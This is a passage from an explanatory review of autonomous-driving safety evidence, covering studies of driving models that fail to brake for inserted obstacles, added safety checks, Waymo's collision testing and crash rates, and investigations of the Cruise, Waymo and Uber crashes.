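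The models might have treated the inserted objects as artefacts because the objects are not fully photorealistic, but an ordinary object detector found them in 99.3% of the images. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM on unedited images of real stationary vehicles, changing only the input speed. With 1.5 seconds of warning, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough.

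### Reasoning that names the pedestrian

In the large majority of cases with an inserted pedestrian, the Alpamayo models' written reasoning named the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but most of the trajectories did not brake hard enough. The models were worse at describing inserted cars. The cars were stationary, but Alpamayo 1.5 described them that way in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in only 24%, perhaps because the vehicle ahead is usually moving in their training data.

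Theodoridis and colleagues also swapped the reasoning between the original and edited scenes. Showing the models the object improved safety more than giving them reasoning about it. When the object was visible, the matching reasoning helped, but both models still collided in most cases even when explicitly instructed to stop immediately.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, traced the problem in Alpamayo 1.5 to its dependence on the ego vehicle's own past speed. Removing the speed history changed the model's planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. When they turned a stopped car sideways across the lane in a simulator, the share of the model's reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.4 m.

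Imitating human drivers could easily teach a model to copy its recent speed. Human drivers normally slow down well before they reach an obstacle, so a recorded vehicle still moving at a steady speed rarely has anything close ahead of it, and copying its recent speed is nearly always right. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in the nuScenes dataset in which a vehicle was still moving at speed toward a stationary obstacle in its path.

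### Teaching one model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues then trained ReCogDrive on edited scenes. For each hazard, they kept the human driver's path but replaced the speeds with steady braking, at up to 8 m/s², to stop the vehicle 1 m before the object. A third of the training scenes contained hazards, a third were unedited, and a third had the same objects beside the vehicle's path so that the model would not learn to brake for every inserted object. They trained only the action head, for 276 steps.

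After the training, showing the model the object raised the share of safe plans by an average of 41.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 before, while the score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The training also helped with standing animals, which it had not included, and with real stationary vehicles, where the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, its features probably already indicated that the path was blocked.

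However, a standing pedestrian or a parked car tests whether the model reacts to what is already there, not whether it can infer what someone will do next. The crossing pedestrian does move, but ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM receive only the current frame and can only estimate the movement from the person's posture. AutoVLA also receives earlier frames and still gained less than one point, so missing history does not fully explain the small gains. The larger gains of the Alpamayo models do not clearly show that they infer intentions either, because slight braking is often enough to let a crossing pedestrian walk clear.

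Testing intention inference would require pairs of pedestrians who approach the kerb in the same way before one stops and the other steps out. The fine-tuning could make such cases harder for the model, because it trains the model to keep driving past people standing beside its path, which is wrong when someone is about to cross rather than waiting for a bus.

All six are research models with published weights, so the results do not measure the safety of deployed robotaxis. The test is also open-loop and scores a single plan, while a vehicle on the road would keep replanning. Cercola and colleagues ran closed-loop simulations in which a car stopped ahead of the ego vehicle, and replanning did not solve the problem. In the 24 scenes where avoiding the car required braking, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit it in 13.

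### Two other image-editing studies

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead removed real pedestrians from images, which avoids the question of whether an inserted person looks real. It tested six models on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. Most of the recorded vehicles were stationary, so it also ran the models with the vehicle's input speed set to 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where that person went. The plan made with the pedestrian visible moved clearly away from them in only 15 of these cases, or 1.9%. On nuScenes images, darkening the picture to resemble night changed the plans two to four times as much as removing the pedestrian did.

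*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a wider range of hazards to nuScenes scenes, including collapsed road surfaces and conflicts at junctions. Across 3,181 pairs of images, seven planners drove into the hazardous area in 78% to 92% of cases. These rates don't show how many of the hazards left enough room to stop. The test by Theodoridis and colleagues is easier to interpret because they controlled the warning time and included scenes like those each model was trained on.

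Yang and colleagues come closest to testing prediction, because their pedestrians are real and the score depends on where those pedestrians later walked. But if a plan ignores a pedestrian altogether, researchers cannot tell from it whether the model misjudged the pedestrian's intention. All three studies tested AutoVLA, and it reacted weakly in each, so a flaw in one editing method is unlikely to explain its results.

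### Adding a separate safety check

A hybrid system lets the end-to-end model drive but checks its output. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added such a check to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model for the CARLA driving simulator. Five rules set limits on acceleration and steering, based on obstacles in the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and the risk of skidding. The rule for obstacles uses a stopping distance similar to that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If the model proposes a command x₀ outside the limits, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted command:

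x* = the x within the limits that minimises ‖x − x₀‖²

On routes with unfamiliar hazards, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and the share of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. The drop in collisions is from about 19 of 300 runs to 9, so its size is uncertain. The vehicle also drove too slowly more often and ran out of time on more routes. On familiar routes, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.3%.

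Cercola and colleagues built their check into the action head of Alpamayo 1.5. Each time the model refines a trajectory, the software also shifts the trajectory away from positions beyond a safe stopping point. When the software was given the stopped car's exact position, this correction reduced the 13 collisions to none. The correction takes less than 4 milliseconds, but the model itself needed 2.3 seconds per plan in their tests. A car at 50 km/h travels 32 m in that time.

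A deployed vehicle would have to estimate the obstacle's position itself. At new locations in one simulator, estimates from the model's own features worked nearly as well as exact positions. In another simulator, classifiers trained on those features distinguished cars from empty road more easily than stopped cars from moving ones. A check that cannot tell whether a car is moving would brake for ordinary traffic.

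Checks based on distance and speed also depend on a correct description of the scene. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that they are not designed to catch a model's errors when it gets a direction wrong or detects an object that isn't there. The check on TransFuser v6 gets most of its information from the network it is meant to correct, although radar lets it detect some obstacles that the network does not recognise.

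A separate safety check on an end-to-end model's plan still requires predicting what other road users will do. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that checking a planned trajectory for collisions is valid only if the forecast of everyone else's motion is accurate. Suppose the model plans for the ego vehicle to cross a junction at 10 m/s. The ego vehicle is 20 m from the conflict point, and an oncoming car is stopped 5 m from that point, waiting to turn left. A check that assumes constant velocity will find no collision, because the other car is stationary. If that car sets off at 3 m/s², it reaches the conflict point after 1.8 seconds, just before the ego vehicle. A check that covers everything the car could physically do will reject the plan, but it will also stop the ego vehicle for every driver who is only waiting.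 To distinguish drivers who are about to turn from those who will keep waiting, the check needs an estimate of whether the other driver intends to go.

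## Results from tests and from crashes on public roads

Most of the experiments described so far used research models or simulated traffic. Waymo has also published tests of the complete software that drives its robotaxis, and crash counts for its fleet. These results show how well the whole vehicle avoids collisions, but it is much harder to tell from them how much inferring intentions contributes.

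### Staged and simulated surprises

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo tests new software in the responder role, the position of a road user who must react to another's surprising action. For example, a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the road. The procedure is as follows:

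1. Engineers list the conflicts that could occur where the vehicles will operate, using crash records, recordings of near-misses and Waymo's own test drives.
2. Test drivers stage many of these conflicts on a closed track while a vehicle records them with its sensors. Mannequins replace people when the conflict is too dangerous. Engineers can then change the other road users' speeds or positions in the recording to make a collision more likely. They simulate the conflicts that nobody can safely stage, including the sensor signals.
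3. The new software drives through every scenario in simulation.
4. The simulator repeats each scenario with the emergency response of a reference driver, a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the conflict.
5. Waymo counts the collisions and the cases with a substantial risk of serious injury. The software must do at least as well as the reference driver on both counts in every group of similar conflicts.

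Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Just under half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts, so readers cannot tell how far it exceeded the passing mark.

The list of scenarios was also incomplete. Waymo checked it against 419 simulated collisions in which the software was in the responder role. The simulations were based on test drives where a human operator had taken over, and calculated what would have happened if the operator had not. About a quarter of the collisions (106) matched no scenario on the list. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included. Waymo then added scenarios for the missing cases.

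Fewer simulated collisions do not always mean better driving. In one group of pedestrian conflicts, a new release collided more often than the previous one because it braked earlier and harder, while the older software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Kusano and colleagues considered the new behaviour more cautious and left it unchanged, since the release still met the standard.

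### How the reference driver's response time is set

A simple reference driver would have a fixed response time. In 2000, Marc Green proposed about 0.7 seconds for events a driver expects, 1.25 seconds for unexpected ones and 1.5 seconds for sudden intrusions. But in real traffic it is often unclear when the response time should begin, for example when a car drifts slowly out of its lane and there is no single signal to react to.

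Waymo's model makes the response time depend on how quickly the surprise develops. Analysts mark the moment T₁ when the other road user's behaviour first becomes surprising and the moment T₂ when the surprising event is fully apparent. The response time is then

α + β·(T₂ − T₁)

where α and β come from recorded crashes and near-crashes of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. For illustration, suppose α is 0.5 seconds, β is 0.8, and the response time is counted from T₁. If a pedestrian jumps out from behind a lorry and the surprise takes 0.2 seconds to develop, the reference driver responds after 0.66 seconds. If a car takes two seconds to drift out of its lane, the response comes after 2.1 seconds.

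Reducing α is similar to choosing a faster group of human drivers. Waymo uses a smaller α for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter in those conflicts. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on a number that Waymo chooses, and Kusano and colleagues do not publish it.

Once the reference driver responds, the braking builds to 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds. The simulator also tries braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best of the three outcomes. This favours the reference driver, because a human has to pick a direction without knowing the outcomes.

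The comparison covers only the emergency response. The reference driver starts at the speed and position that Waymo's software had reached when the conflict began. If the software slows because a waiting car might pull out, the reference driver also starts from that lower speed. Inferring the other driver's intention early therefore helps the software and the reference driver equally, and the comparison excludes conflicts that the software prevents.

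A newer model, ReD, could fill this gap. Waymo (2026) introduced this reference driver in June, having developed it with researchers at TU Delft. ReD updates its estimates as a situation develops, allows for uncertainty about what other road users intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also act before a conflict arises, and it doesn't need analysts to mark T₁ and T₂. The announcement includes no results comparing Waymo's vehicles with ReD.

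### Fatal crashes with the driver replaced

Kusano and colleagues justify the older reference driver partly by its performance in reconstructed fatal crashes, where it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in the responder role. The figure comes from *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a companion study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues that also tested Waymo's software.

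The study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results. Where the road and vehicle were suitable, Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software was in the responder role in 39 cases. In three of these, another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind, which neither the software nor the reference driver could have prevented.

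In 20 of the remaining 36 cases, the software avoided the collision without braking or steering hard. The other 16 required urgent action:

| | Waymo's software | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The 84% therefore applies to 16 conflicts and assumes that the reference driver had driven like Waymo's software up to that point. A difference of two collisions in 16 cases could easily be due to chance. The injury results are somewhat stronger, because the software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where either it or the reference driver collided.

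All six cases involved a driver turning left across the ego vehicle's path. In three of them, the reference driver had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the software's advantage mainly to responding earlier. The software may have recognised the turn from a smaller movement, or processed the same evidence faster than a human would.

The 20 cases without urgent action are more relevant to intention inference than the emergencies, which they outnumber. Scanlon and colleagues credit the software with noticing the other driver's behaviour early enough to act gently. However, the software also kept to the speed limit and chose larger gaps, which would have helped even with poor forecasts. Waymo could separate these effects by rerunning the same crashes with the same planner but with forecasts that assume constant velocity. The study did not include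 that comparison.

### Crash rates through June 2026

Waymo also compares its vehicles' crash rates on public roads with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison excludes motorways and uses an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of each city.

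The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured, regardless of fault. The 95% limits, calculated from the published counts, allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the figure for human drivers as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
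| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes of all types than human drivers would have had, with limits of 79% and 85%. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% lower, but this figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, so the limits are wider, at 85% and 99%. Waymo does not yet have enough mileage to compare deaths separately.

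*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025) also found a 96% reduction in intersection crashes over 56.7 million miles, with limits of 87% and 99%. As the distance grew nearly fivefold, the range narrowed but the estimate stayed the same.

The limits do not account for errors in the figure for human drivers. Many human drivers never report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo increases the recorded number, assuming that 32% are missing. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, although human drivers' crashes probably go unreported more often than Waymo's.

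All these figures come from Waymo, but other researchers can check them because the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crash reports it counted. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison and found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. This category includes crashes without injuries, so the 68% and the 82% measure different things.

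Another objection is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless vehicles in reported crashes had no passengers, and that this lack of passengers explained about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash caused an injury. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people inside and outside its vehicles, and that airbags inflate even when a vehicle is empty. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, so empty vehicles are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

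### Why crash rates cannot isolate intention inference

The 97% reduction in single-vehicle crashes shows how much safer a robotaxi can be without inferring anyone's intentions, because most of these crashes involve no other road user. A robotaxi doesn't drink, fall asleep or look at a phone, and its developers design it to obey the speed limit. These advantages also help it avoid other types of crash.

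The intersection figures provide some evidence about the responder role. If every collision between two vehicles has one driver who causes the conflict and one who has to respond, human drivers would be in each role about 202 times out of 404. A vehicle that never caused a conflict but responded no better than a human would reduce its crashes by only half. Even if Waymo's vehicles were the responders in all 15 of their crashes, they would have had 93% fewer crashes in that role than the 202 for human drivers.

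Waymo's vehicles must therefore avoid most of the intersection collisions that other drivers would cause. They could do this by recognising early that someone is about to turn or run a red light, but also by approaching more slowly, seeing in every direction at once or braking sooner after the other car moves. The crash counts don't show which of these is responsible.

Rear-end crashes show the opposite pattern. Jang studied federal reports of rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, an airbag or a tow. Driverless vehicles struck another vehicle from behind 0.121 times for every time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 injury crashes of this type, Waymo's vehicles struck another vehicle about 9 times and were struck about 79 times. Human drivers would have struck another vehicle about 85 times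 and been struck about 85 times. Almost all of the 48% reduction would then come from running into the vehicle ahead less often. This is a rough estimate, because the federal reports cover several companies and an earlier period.

Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and so can include companies that don't publish theirs. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, 0.23 to 0.46 times as large depending on the definitions. Misjudging a driver's intention should matter most in this type of crash. However, a language model classified the crashes from descriptions written by the operators, and the official data fields aren't enough to confirm which vehicles were turning across another's path. The share also includes crashes in which the automated vehicle was the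 one turning.

### The bus, the pickup and the pedestrian

Investigations of individual crashes are better evidence about prediction than crash rates, because they can trace a late reaction to a particular forecast.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus that had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's sensors detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car therefore braked too late, even though its sensors could detect the rear section slowing. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* put the impact speed at about 10 mph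 (16 km/h) and called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable.

Suppose the bus was moving at 5 m/s and slowed at 2 m/s². After 1.5 seconds, a forecast that assumed constant speed would place it 2.25 m too far ahead and overestimate its speed by 3 m/s. Knowing that the sections were connected should have helped, because a slowing rear is strong evidence that the front is slowing too. Instead, the software let its expectation of how the hidden front would move override its measurement of the rear.

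Cruise's vehicles had driven more than a million driverless miles and met articulated buses every day without another collision of this kind. The error could occur only if the bus's front section disappeared from view and the bus slowed within the next few seconds. Cruise updated all its vehicles within two days and recalled the earlier software, which was on 300 vehicles.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle, partly in the next lane. Both Waymos approached from behind in that lane and hit it at low relative speed. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) notes that no one was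 hurt and neither car was carrying passengers.

The recall report doesn't state where the software predicted the pickup would go. The software may have wrongly predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, as vehicles normally do. If a vehicle travels along the road at 10 m/s with its body turned 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, that prediction will be nearly 7 m off to the side after two seconds. The pickup's recorded positions would have shown its actual direction of travel.

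In the worst of the three cases, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 20 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², the vehicle could have stopped in 29 m.

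The software switched several times between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside crosswalks.

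Losing the earlier positions makes even steady walking hard to detect. If each measured position has an error of 10 cm, a speed calculated from two positions 0.2 seconds apart has an error of about 0.7 m/s, half of normal walking speed. With positions two seconds apart, the error is only 0.07 m/s, so the motion of a person crossing at 1.3 m/s is clear regardless of how the software classifies her.

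With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that Herzberg was in the vehicle's path, too late to stop but early enough to reduce the impact speed considerably. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking at a phone, and the vehicle hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

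In all three cases, the sensors detected the other road user in time, but the software relied on an assumption about what kind of object it was instead of on how it was moving. A simple forecast from the visible object's track would probably have been better each time. These cases don't show that physics-based forecasts are better overall, because crash investigations leave out the times when a more complex forecast prevented a crash.

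Longer observation would have helped more in some cases than in others. The Cruise car's software only had to give more weight to what the car could already measure. The pickup that the Waymo cars encountered moved unusually for minutes, so longer observation would not have corrected a wrong assumption about how it moved. Uber's software tracked for longer but repeatedly discarded the data it had recorded.

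Only two of the three were failures to infer an intention. The bus driver meant to stop and Herzberg meant to cross, but nobody was driving the pickup, so there was no intention to infer. A list of manoeuvres that drivers might choose would not have included its motion. Waymo's recall over officers' hand signals involved another kind of failure, because the vehicles had to retain an instruction that could not be inferred from movement alone.

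As a safeguard, the ego vehicle could keep comparing each forecast with what happens next, as it can with a plan announced by radio. In the bus example, the forecast speed would be wrong by 1 m/s after half a second. The planner could then discard the forecast and assume that the bus will keep slowing. This check alone would not have prevented the crash in Tempe, because the software would still have needed to keep the earlier positions and act on them without the one-second delay.

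### When a correct warning is not enough

Some collisions happen after the driverless vehicle has recognised the danger and braked. Jang found that in crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. When another vehicle turned into its path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of these vehicles may have stopped for unrelated reasons or in a bad place, but none could have braked any further.

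Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when an oncoming SUV, speeding at 25 m/s, starts to cross into its lane 60 m ahead. If the ego vehicle starts braking at 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds, it stops after about 1.5 seconds. The SUV hits it 0.6 seconds later, still at 25 m/s. Braking makes the crash less severe by reducing the closing speed from 35 to 25 m/s. To avoid the crash, the ego vehicle has to leave the SUV's path, which requires free space and a correct forecast of where the SUV will go. If the SUV's driver has lost control, they are not carrying out any manoeuvre, so the ego vehicle can base that forecast only on physics.

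The ego vehicle can also be hit from behind when it yields correctly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact in 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a human operator on board. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, which was stationary in eight of those 14.

A vehicle that has stopped for a pedestrian can do little to avoid being hit from behind. If a car 20 m behind is approaching at 50 km/h and its driver has not noticed the stopped vehicle, the impact is 1.4 seconds away. Even if the stopped vehicle correctly infers that the driver is distracted, it cannot move forward without endangering the pedestrian.

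Recognising the pedestrian's intention sooner could still help by letting the ego vehicle slow gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react. Waymo's collision avoidance tests do not measure this benefit. They exclude rear impacts to the ego vehicle from the collision count and do not estimate whether its emergency braking would cause someone else to hit it.
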